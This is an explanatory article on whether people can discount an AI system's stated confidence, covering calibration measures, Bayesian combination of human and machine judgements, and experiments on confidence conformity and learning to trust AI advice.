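# Can people discount an AI system's stated confidence?

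## What discounting a machine's confidence means

Many AI systems indicate how likely their answers are to be right. A medical imaging program may print a percentage, a forecasting tool may colour a cell green or amber, and a chatbot may write "almost certainly" or "possibly". People use these signs to decide how much to rely on an answer. The signs are often inaccurate, so it matters in practice whether a person who knows or suspects this can give them less weight, or none.

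In November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared ProFound Detection V4.0, an iCAD program that marks suspicious areas on three-dimensional mammograms. The program gives each mark a "Certainty of Finding" between 0% and 100%, which the clearance document describes as its confidence that the finding is malignant. The radiologist then confirms or dismisses the mark. She might think a faint density is probably benign and then see 90% next to it. How much should the 90% change her judgment, and can she keep it from changing her judgment more than that?

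A comparison table in the same document calls the figure a "relative score", which may mean only that a finding scored 90% is more suspicious than one scored 70%, not that 90 in 100 such findings turn out to be cancer. The document's accuracy measures don't settle whether the score is also a probability. One of them, the area under the ROC curve (0.87 for this version), is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free one, and it would stay the same if iCAD halved every score. Some clinicians still read the score as a probability. *Contrast-Enhanced Mammography and Deep Learning-Derived Malignancy Scoring in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtype Assessment*, a clinical paper that used an earlier version of the program, describes the scores as the estimated probability of malignancy. That may be correct, but confirming it would require checking how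 often findings with a given score turned out to be cancer.

### Confidence and calibration

*Stated confidence* is the chance an AI system gives that its answer is right, expressed as a number, a colour or words. *Self-confidence* is a person's estimate of the chance that their own unaided judgement is right. *Discounting* means giving a stated confidence less weight than it would have if taken at face value, or no weight at all.

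*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) define the term more carefully in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They sort cases into groups, and call a predictor calibrated with respect to that grouping if the confidence it assigns to an answer equals the answer's average probability within the group. For example, iCAD tested its program on 952 exams, 251 of them with cancer. If all the exams are treated as one group, a program that displayed 26% for every exam would be calibrated but useless to a radiologist. If each case forms its own group, a calibrated predictor gives the true probability every time. Machine-learning researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, which falls between these two extremes.

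The common summary measure is the *expected calibration error*, which Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, credit to Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues (2015). One sorts N answers into M bins by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin, |Bₘ|:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

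In an example set of 100 answers, 50 have a stated confidence of 90%, and 40 of those are right, a gap of 10 points. Another 30 have a confidence of 70%, and 21 are right, so there is no gap. The last 20 have a confidence of 60%, and 16 are right, a gap of 20 points in the other direction. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 points. If all 100 answers go into one bin, however, the average confidence is 78%, the accuracy is 77%, and the error is only 1 point. The error therefore depends on the choice of bins. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four, and Li and Steyvers use eleven. The formula also ignores the sign of each gap, so a user who learns that a system has an error of 9 points still does not know whether to adjust a particular confidence figure up or down.

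### What a stated confidence can change

Seeing 90% may affect the radiologist's answer, changing her reading from benign to malignant. If she already thought the density was malignant, it may instead raise her confidence in the final joint answer, the one she reaches with the software's help. It may also raise her self-confidence, so that a week later, with the software switched off, she feels surer of her own readings than she did before she used it.

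Studies often mix these up, partly because people use the word "confidence" for two of them. Li and colleagues separate them by asking people to report their confidence before the AI's answer appears, after it appears, and again in a later round without any AI. Advice can affect one without affecting another. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments on advice between people. They found that advice could raise people's confidence even when they did not change their estimates, and that it did so most when it was close to their initial estimates. An experimenter who recorded only the estimates would have concluded that these people ignored the advice.

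A rational person should let a machine's stated confidence affect both the answer and the confidence in the joint answer, to the extent that the figure carries information about the case. It should not affect a radiologist's confidence in her own skill, because a 90% on this morning's scan is evidence only about that scan. As Li and colleagues point out, if self-confidence changes while accuracy stays the same, calibration must change too. It can improve by luck, since an overconfident person who works with a less confident machine may become more realistic. The one good reason for the machine to change her self-confidence is that a system with a known good record keeps agreeing with her, which is evidence of her own accuracy. That evidence comes from the agreement and the record, and the size of the percentages adds little.

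### How experiments measure advice-taking

Most of the evidence comes from one design, the *judge-advisor experiment*, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995 for advice between people. A participant (the judge) makes a first estimate, receives advice, then makes a final estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers adopted the design to study advice from AI, with a surge of studies from about 2020.

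For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*, calculated as (final − first) / (advice − first). Someone who first estimates 60, receives advice of 90 and settles on 75 has moved 15 of a possible 30, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Values fall outside that range when people overshoot the advice or move away from it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts these at perhaps less than 5% of cases. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so it can't measure the effect of exact agreement, where only the person's confidence is left to change.

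People generally move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an advisor's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. People discount advice more when the advisor seems poor, but they still give it about two thirds of the weight they give advice from someone who seems good. Whether 32% is too much or too little depends on how good the advice was, which the weight alone does not measure.

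When people choose between fixed options, there is no distance between answers to divide, so researchers instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or count two kinds of error. *Overreliance* is following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement was right, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct AI advice when one's own judgement was wrong. One suspected source of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

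None of these measures isolates the effect of the stated confidence. A participant who switches to the AI's answer might have switched without seeing a percentage. To measure the percentage's effect, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the answer the same.

### The rational benchmark

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely beforehand. A person is 60% sure of A, and an AI system answers B with a stated confidence of 80%. How much should the person's confidence in A change?

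Odds make the calculation easy. The machine's 80% for B corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The person's 60% for A leaves 40% for B, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the odds multiply to give 4 × 0.67 = 2.67, which is a probability of 2.67/3.67, or about 73%, for B. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, on a scale where zero means even chances. The machine's answer counts 1.39 towards B and the person's own judgement counts 0.41 towards A, which leaves 0.98 towards B.

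Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend this rule for people who learn one another's degrees of belief, and trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole. They offer it as a shortcut that gives the same result as full Bayesian updating if the other party is suitably more likely to report a high figure for a proposition when it is true. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, build on a result of Dietrich's that lets the rule be read naturally, for opinions about objective chances, as adding the other party's evidence to one's own.

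If the AI is overconfident and its answers at 80% are right only 70% of the time, the person should use 70%, or odds of 2.33. The product is then 1.56, and the chance of B is about 61%. The right discount takes 12 points off the person's confidence in B, but B is still the better answer. With even prior odds, the better choice is always the answer of whichever party is more likely to be right, so a discount changes the choice only if the machine's real accuracy is below the person's own. This is the case for someone who starts out 75% sure of A, as the middle row shows.

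| The person's own view | Chance of B if the AI's 80% answers are right 80% of the time | Chance of B if they are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of A | 73% | 61% |
| 75% sure of A | 57% | 44% |
| 60% sure of B | 86% | 78% |

In the top row, a participant who discounts perfectly and one who does not discount at all both answer B, so their choices alone don't show which one discounted. Even sensible use of advice produces some overreliance. A participant who rightly answers B at 73% will still be wrong 27 times in 100, and each of those errors counts as overreliance because the person's first judgement was right and the machine's answer was wrong.

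The bottom row is relevant to *confidence conformity*, in which a person's confidence moves towards the confidence another party expresses (Li and colleagues call it confidence alignment). When a calibrated machine agrees with the person on independent grounds, the person should end up surer than either was. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, and give the example of two doctors who are 97% and 96% sure of the same conclusion and should both move to 99.8%. A participant who copied the machine's 80% would be too confident in the top row and not confident enough in the bottom one. Conformity is therefore not an error in itself, and to judge it an experimenter has to know how confident the person should have become.

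Of the benchmark's assumptions, the even prior is the easier one to relax. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If one of them reports being 80% sure of sun on Saturday, the others learn nothing new, and only a figure above 80% is evidence for sun. Similarly, if 26% of exams contain cancer and both the radiologist and a calibrated program take that into account, a score of 40% is evidence for cancer, even though it is below 50%.

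A lack of independence is harder to correct for. The radiologist and the program look at the same images, so they may well be misled by the same shadow. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising the odds of a partly dependent source to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the AI's odds of 4 shrink to 2, and the chance of B in the original example drops from 73% to 57%. They leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations in general. But if the machine has all of the person's evidence and more, and uses it well, the person should adopt the machine's 80% outright.

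Algorithms that combine a person's judgment with a model's face the same difficulty. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan and colleagues (2021) first recalibrate the model's probability for each possible answer, then multiply it by the probability that the person would give their label if that answer were true. This method assumes that, given the true answer, the person and the model err independently. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and the combined prediction becomes increasingly miscalibrated.

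People also have information that the machine lacks, such as how the patient looked when she walked in. Nalisnick and colleagues review user studies in which better-calibrated confidence figures failed to produce better decisions, and report an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez based on this extra information. A figure can be calibrated over all cases and still be wrong in the cases where the doctor has reasons for doubt that the system lacks. To be a good guide, it would have to be calibrated separately at each level of the doctor's own confidence. So even a person who knows a system's overall record exactly may not know how to correct its stated confidence in a given case.

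### Ignoring a figure and correcting it

"Discounting" covers two quite different policies. A person can ignore the figure, or can translate it into the accuracy it really stands for. Li and Steyvers, in their model of how people learn to do this, write the translation as a straight line in log odds:

log odds of the accuracy one expects = b + w × log odds of the stated confidence

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the machine and *w* is their sensitivity to its stated confidence. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the person takes every confidence figure at face value. With *w* = 0, the person ignores the figures and expects the same accuracy whatever the machine reports. A negative *w* suits a machine that is right less often when its confidence is high, since its figures are still informative if the person treats higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

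To correct an AI system's stated confidence across its range, a user needs experience at several levels of confidence. Suppose a user has learned only that "80%" really means 70%. A lower sensitivity (w = 0.61, b = 0) and a lower baseline (w = 1, b = −0.54) both fit that fact, but the first corrects a stated 95% to 86%, and the second corrects it to 92%.

Ignoring an AI's stated confidence takes less knowledge than correcting it, but loses information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of this result in a 1931 paper. Suppose a person is 60% sure of their answer to every question and is right 60% of the time. An AI states 90% confidence on half the questions and is right on 85% of those. On the other half it states 65% and is right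 on 55%. A person who ignores the AI altogether gets 60% right. A person who takes its stated confidence at face value always follows it, since even 65% is higher than 60%, and gets 70% right. A person who ignores the stated confidence but knows that the AI is right 70% of the time overall also gets 70%. A person who corrects the stated confidence follows the AI when it states 90%, trusts their own judgement when it states 65%, and gets 72.5%.

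In this example, ignoring the figures lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and ignoring the machine lowers it by 12.5. Suppose a worse machine's answers were right 65% of the time at the higher figure and 50% at the lower. A person who took its figures at face value would be right 57.5% of the time, less often than when working alone, while a person who corrected them would still be right 62.5% of the time. Good's theorem holds in both cases, but it assumes an agent who responds to evidence rationally. Someone who cannot help taking the figure at face value may do better not seeing it.

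Researchers disagree about how far people can meet that condition, and hold roughly three views. The first is that the influence of a machine's stated confidence is largely involuntary, much like *anchoring*, in which a number people have seen affects their later estimate even when they know it is irrelevant. The second is that people can learn to correct for a machine's confidence if they get enough *correctness feedback*, meaning that they are told after each case whether they or the machine was right. The third, which mainly concerns experts, is that they already discount machines too much, and that the advice they reject would have corrected more of their mistakes than it would have caused.

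## The view that people absorb a machine's confidence without choosing to

The view that people absorb a machine's confidence involuntarily is based on the observation that when two people work on the same task and can each see how sure the other is, their confidence tends to converge. If the same thing happens with machines, a radiologist who works beside a program that usually reports 90% confidence may become surer of her own readings without deciding to trust the program. Warning her that the program is overconfident might then do little, because it would change her opinion of the program but not her tendency to match its confidence.

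The strict form of this view holds that people can't stop a machine's confidence from influencing them even when they try. Most of the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the influence occurs when nobody has asked people to resist it, and sometimes when it makes their judgments worse. The difference matters because a person may have good reasons to follow a confident partner and may stop once those reasons disappear.

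### How confidence spreads between people

People who saw the same event sometimes adopt parts of each other's accounts of it, which psychologists call memory conformity. Yue, Miyoshi and Yue (2021), in *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, asked whether confidence spreads similarly. They showed 38 people 45 short animations of a moving figure, then mixed those clips with 45 new ones and asked which had appeared before. Participants answered on a slider from −100 (no) to +100 (yes), then saw three other answers, one after another, and could move the slider each time. A computer generated these answers at random, within a range that depended on the participant's own first answer.

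When the first added answer fell on the opposite side of the scale from their own, participants switched sides in 44.8% of 517 cases. Nearly all who switched had been unsure to begin with. An agreeing answer raised participants' confidence more than an opposing answer lowered it, so they tended to grow surer of their initial view over the three rounds.

Some of this is sensible under the odds rule. If a participant became more confident after a less confident witness agreed with them, Yue and colleagues class the change as "anti-conformity", because it moves away from the witness's figure. But a participant who took the added answers for real, independent memories would have been right to become more confident. The influence also seems to have been limited to the clip in question, as Yue and colleagues found no sign that participants came to regard any of the three sources as especially trustworthy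 or untrustworthy.

Research on *confidence matching* describes a longer-lasting effect, in which two people's average confidence becomes more alike over many cases. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential experiment by Bang and colleagues. Two people judged each case separately, then saw each other's answer and confidence, and the computer took the more confident answer as the pair's joint decision. The partners' confidence became more similar than that of people working alone, and more similar still when they received feedback.

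That result has a strategic explanation. If one partner always reports 90%, the other's answers count only when they report more than 90%. Matching lets both partners influence the decision, which works well when they are equally skilled and less well when they are not. But Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which matching appeared almost immediately even though the partners made no joint decision. In their own study of 105 pairs answering general-knowledge questions, Blanchard and colleagues found matching in ordinary spoken discussion as well. They cite earlier evidence that the less confident partner usually raises their confidence by more than the other lowers theirs. A program with fixed confidence scores does not adjust to its user, so any convergence has to come from the user.

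The confidence people report may differ from the confidence they feel. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to separate the two in experiments with 29 and 59 people. Participants judged, for example, which of two boxes held more dots, and reported their confidence. On two thirds of the trials they then saw the answer and confidence of a partner. They believed the partner was an earlier participant of similar skill, but it was a program that was right about 80% of the time. Its confidence averaged 67% in one half of the session and 92% in the other. Since participants reported their own confidence before they saw the partner's, any influence had to carry over from earlier trials.

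Participants were clearly more confident when paired with the surer of two partners, whose average confidence differed by 25 points. In a version without feedback, where payment rewarded accurate confidence reports, participants' confidence was 4.5 points higher with the surer partner in the first experiment and 5.7 points higher in the second, roughly a fifth of the gap between the partners. In a version with feedback, where the more confident answer counted for both members of the pair, the differences were 7.4 and 7.5 points, roughly three tenths of the gap.

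Friedemann and colleagues measured private confidence on the remaining third of the trials, where participants could look at an easier version of the image before committing to an answer. Someone who feels surer should look again less often. In the version without feedback, participants tended to look again less often when they had the more confident partner, though the direct comparisons were weak (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10). In the version with feedback and joint decisions, the trend was, if anything, in the opposite direction. So participants changed the confidence they reported in both versions, but may have changed the confidence they felt only in the version without feedback, where a partner's confidence was one of the few clues to how hard the task was. This looks more like people drawing an inference from limited evidence than absorbing a partner's confidence automatically.

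However, Andreassen, Frith and Yon found that changes in how people communicate their confidence to others can also change their private confidence when they are alone. A person might start by matching a colleague's tone for tactical reasons and end up feeling as sure as they sound.

### Why a machine might have the same effect

Li and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation. People copy behaviour they observe, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing, and they may copy confidence too. Li and colleagues extend this to machines using the "computers are social actors" theory, which Clifford Nass and others developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, people automatically apply social habits to computers, even though they know a computer is not a person. Someone who picks up a colleague's certainty might then pick up a program's confidence percentages in the same way.

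Another possibility is that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this by asking pairs of people to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each person had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see, but only one of the pictures was a good likeness of the suspect, while the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners could talk, and the person with the better picture tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect was about as strong over instant messages as face to face, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a speaker's voice or expression. Most people also encounter an AI system's confidence as text on a screen.

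Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge usually works between people with shared interests. In the pilot study for the photograph task, people who matched a good likeness to the right face were about 71% confident on average, compared with 38% for those who matched a poor likeness to a wrong one. A machine's confidence score may reflect its knowledge much less accurately, and a user who relies on the heuristic out of habit has no protection against that mismatch.

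These explanations lead to different predictions about discounting. If people imitate whatever confidence surrounds them, exposure alone should affect them, and learning that a machine is unreliable shouldn't help much. If they read confidence as a sign of knowledge, its effect should weaken once they have reason to doubt it. Pulford and colleagues point out that a used-car dealer's confidence is unlikely to sway a customer, because their interests differ. They also cite research in which people gave confident speakers the benefit of the doubt until feedback showed that the speakers were poorly calibrated. People may therefore use the confidence heuristic by default but rely on it less when they have reason to doubt the speaker.

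### The income-prediction experiment

The most direct evidence about AI comes from the experiment that Li and colleagues ran with 270 US adults recruited online. Participants guessed whether each of 120 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Working on their own, they judged 40 people, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 on their own. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases (80%) and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

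In the middle stage, participants reported their self-confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each case, so any influence must have carried over from earlier cases, as in the dot experiments.

Li and colleagues also varied the AI's role. A third of the participants received its advice and then made the final decision. For another third, the computer used whichever answer had the higher confidence, the participant's or the AI's. The rest gave their own answers, but the AI's decision was final. Half of each group received feedback on correctness after every case.

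The main measure was the distance between a participant's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4%. This distance shrank when the AI was introduced and stayed smaller after it was removed. The table gives the reduction since the first stage, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), so larger numbers mean people's confidence moved closer to the AI's.

| Participants | While using the AI | Afterwards, working alone |
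|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without correctness feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With correctness feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not statistically significant) |

These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. People moved towards the AI's confidence, but most did not adopt it. In the group that received advice, the distance between their confidence and the AI's had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points during AI use. On that scale, the overall reduction of 0.42 is only about 2 points, and participants in that group were still 7.9 points away from the AI on average.

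The AI's role made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against a strategic explanation. Only participants whose answers competed with the AI's had to sound confident to be heard, but the confidence of those who only watched also moved toward the AI's. Li and colleagues see this as indirect support for imitation.

Feedback weakened the effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, whereas in Bang and colleagues' it strengthened matching between people. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Bang and colleagues' pairs shared a decision rule that rewarded matching, so feedback could help them see how to balance their influence. Most of Li and colleagues' participants had no such incentive, and they mainly learned from feedback that they were wrong more than a third of the time. The difference feedback made was statistically significant but small.

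People's confidence in their final answers moved much further toward the AI's. Among the 90 people who received advice, it was an average of 3.0 points from the AI's confidence, compared with 7.9 for confidence in their own first answers. It was closer when they ended up agreeing with the AI than when they didn't. Much of this is reasonable when the AI is calibrated, but it is harder to justify the AI's confidence also affecting people's confidence in their own unaided judgment.

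### Did the drift do any harm?

The effect of the drift on calibration depended on how people's confidence compared with their own accuracy and with the AI's confidence. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80.4% took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it would have improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident and would have benefited from a modest rise in confidence.

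Li and colleagues report correlations that fit this pattern. Among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors (r = −0.80 between distance and error, with accuracy held constant). The correlation is strong but largely arithmetic. If a person who is right 64% of the time goes from 70% to 75% confidence, they move closer to the AI's 80% and further from their own accuracy, whatever caused the rise.

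Self-confidence may also have become a worse guide to who was good at the task. In the first stage, people who were more accurate were slightly more confident (r = 0.17). This correlation was already weak, so the drop was small, to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. Neither of these later figures differed significantly from zero.

Among people who received advice, those with worse calibration were more likely to reject the AI's correct answers (r = 0.34) and less likely to follow its wrong ones (r = −0.23). Their final decisions were also somewhat less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that as these people became surer of themselves, they saw less need to defer to the AI. If so, absorbing a machine's confidence can lead people to rely too little on that machine. However, these are correlations between participants, and the same pattern would appear if some people were overconfident from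 the start.

### Other explanations for the drift

Li and colleagues had no comparison group that completed all three stages without an AI, or with an AI that gave answers but no confidence. Every participant also saw the same average AI confidence, 80.4%. Most people began below that level, so anything that made them more confident in general would have brought them closer to it. Practice might have done this. Accuracy did not change between the stages, which suggests that people did not get better at the task, but it could still have come to feel easier. The feedback result doesn't rule this out, because regular news of one's mistakes would also hold back confidence that came from familiarity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a general rise in confidence is a possible confound.

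Two details suggest that the AI caused the change. After the AI was removed, the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's grew again slightly (d = 0.12), whereas further practice should have reduced it. Some people who began above 80% also became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. This second detail is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues show the falls in a graph without counting them, and some would occur by chance. People whose average is unusually high on one set of 40 cases will tend to be less extreme on the next. Only 25 participants averaged above 80.4% during the AI stage, and 29 did afterwards, so few could have shown the effect anyway.

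In the dot experiments, Friedemann and colleagues paired the same people with two equally accurate partners, one whose confidence averaged 67% and one whose confidence averaged 92%. Participants reported more confidence in their own answers when working with the more confident partner. This is good evidence that another party's level of confidence can shift a person's own reports. But participants thought their partners were human, so the evidence about AI is indirect. A closer test would show two groups identical AI answers, with stated confidence averaging 60% for one group and 80% for the other.

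Even if the AI did cause the drift, people may have had reasons for it. An average stated confidence of 80% from the AI is evidence that the eight facts predict income fairly well. Someone who had thought the task was mostly guesswork could reasonably feel more confident after seeing that.

People could also have drawn a conclusion from how often the AI agreed with them. In the group that received advice, participants' first answers matched the AI's at least 69% of the time. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own. If their own accuracy is *p*, they should expect to agree with it at a rate of

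$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

Setting this equal to 0.69 gives *p* = 0.82. The participant would conclude that they were about as good as the AI, although the average participant was right only 64% of the time. If participants' mistakes had been independent of the AI's, someone with 64% accuracy would have agreed with it on only 58% of cases. Participants probably agreed with the AI more often than that because both worked from the same facts and often misjudged the same cases.

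It is unclear whether participants kept even a rough tally of this kind, but the explanation fits the results about as well as imitation does. It accounts for the drift among people who only watched the AI, since they too could compare their answers with the AI's. It also explains the effect of feedback, because people who can see how often they are right don't need to infer it from agreement. If this explanation is right, the drift is a mistake in reasoning about shared errors, and a person could in principle learn to avoid it.

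The experiment is also a limited test of discounting because the AI's 80% confidence was accurate, so feedback gave participants no reason to distrust it. An overconfident AI might have had less influence if its errors at 90% confidence had become obvious. Li and colleagues say the process may differ in that case, for experts, and for AI systems that express confidence in words.

### From confidence to decisions

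A shift of a few points in how sure people feel would matter more if it also changed their decisions. An early experiment in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared people who could see an AI's confidence with people who could not. The 135 participants classified 192 blurred or distorted photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was worse than the average person, one was about equal and one was better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw all the possible answers in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

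With the best classifier, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, which would reduce accuracy from 70% to about 64%, for example. It also raised by 56% the odds that people would change their first answer. Participants learned the correct answer after every photograph, so those with the worst classifier had 192 chances to notice that its confidence was a poor guide. This is probably the best support in these experiments for the idea that displayed confidence is hard to set aside, although the averages don't show whether participants improved towards the end.

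The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the green display also drew attention to answers that other participants never saw highlighted. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not tell whether its low accuracy or its misleading confidence caused the poorer results. Even with this classifier, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones.

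In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) chose the AI's confidence labels themselves. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%. On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, the label was high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

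Advice with helpful labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, and advice with misleading labels raised it by 2. This difference is large, but it is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems, because calibration is a property of groups of answers, not single ones. The experiment compares puzzles on which following the label helps with puzzles on which it hurts, so a gap must appear if people use the labels at all. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

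The labels clearly influenced people without overriding what they had worked out for themselves. Underreliance was more striking than overreliance. When participants began with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, they kept their own answer far more often than they switched. When the AI offered it with high confidence, they usually accepted it. Confident wrong advice misled some participants, but those who had started with the right answer kept it more often than not.

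Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated advice with helpful labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). If so, they made little use of what they sensed. But nobody had told them that the labels might mislead, and the first three puzzles contained no wrong answers or misleading labels. The experiment shows how people treat confidence when they take it on trust, not whether they could discount it after a warning. Anchoring is a closer parallel for that question.

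In a simulated police search, confidence scores affected how closely people thought candidates resembled a robber, but not which candidate they chose. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of the robber and three candidates whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the face with the top score 4.21 on average, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20. However, the candidate with the score of 98 always came first on the page, so position may explain some of the difference.

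When asked who the robber was, 110 participants picked one of the three candidates, all of whom were presumably innocent. They chose the candidates with scores of 98, 90 and 84 in 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of cases, about the split expected by chance. The scores were all fairly high, and many participants did badly on an attention check, so a wider gap between scores or a more attentive group might have given a different result. But other irrelevant information did influence the same people. In a second search, with different faces, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before.

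## The view that people can learn to correct a machine's confidence

On this view, discounting a machine's confidence is a skill that people acquire from experience. A radiologist may take a program's 90% at face value in her first week. If she learns the result of each biopsy, she may notice over a year that the spots it scores at 90% are cancer only 60% of the time, and begin to read 90% as 60%. To show that people acquire this skill, an experiment has to find that they learn which figures to discount and roughly by how much, not just that they grow more distrustful.

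### Fifty trials with feedback

The best evidence is the experiment on which Li and Steyvers based their model of trust. They recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI system had picked as most numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, earning one cent for each correct judgement.

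There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so looking at them could not help participants, and the AI's confidence was the only clue. The AI was simulated and was right half the time, so a participant who always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI confidence, without telling them how that confidence related to accuracy. The table gives the median confidence the AI stated when it was right and when it was wrong, and the share of participants' judgements that were correct.

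| AI's confidence | Stated when right | Stated when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved in all four groups. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. This is evidence against the idea that people cannot help taking a confidence figure at face value. However, participants judged only the AI's answers and never their own, so the result doesn't rule out the drift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found, and people who learn to discount an AI's stated confidence could still become surer of themselves.

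The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials. In the group with the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

### How the model explains the learning

In Li and Steyvers's model, a person multiplies the log odds of the stated confidence by their sensitivity, *w*, and adds their baseline trust, *b*. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 0.5, the person halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the person reads 90% as 75%.

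After each trial, the person compares what they expected with what happened. The prediction error, δ, is 1 minus the expected accuracy if the AI was right, and 0 minus the expected accuracy if it was wrong. Both parameters then change in proportion to the error, at learning rates α that differ from person to person:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad\qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

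Here *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose a participant starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.55, which is close to the average for the overconfident group. The AI states 70%, which has log odds of 0.85, so the participant's expected log odds are 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 1.09, or 75%. The AI is wrong, so δ is −0.75. The group's average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls to 0.28 and *w* to 0.52. The next time the AI states 70%, the participant reads it as 67%.

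An error at a stated confidence of 50% would change only the constant *b*, because the log odds of 50% are zero. To learn *w*, the multiplier on the stated log odds, people have to see the AI succeed and fail at different levels of confidence.

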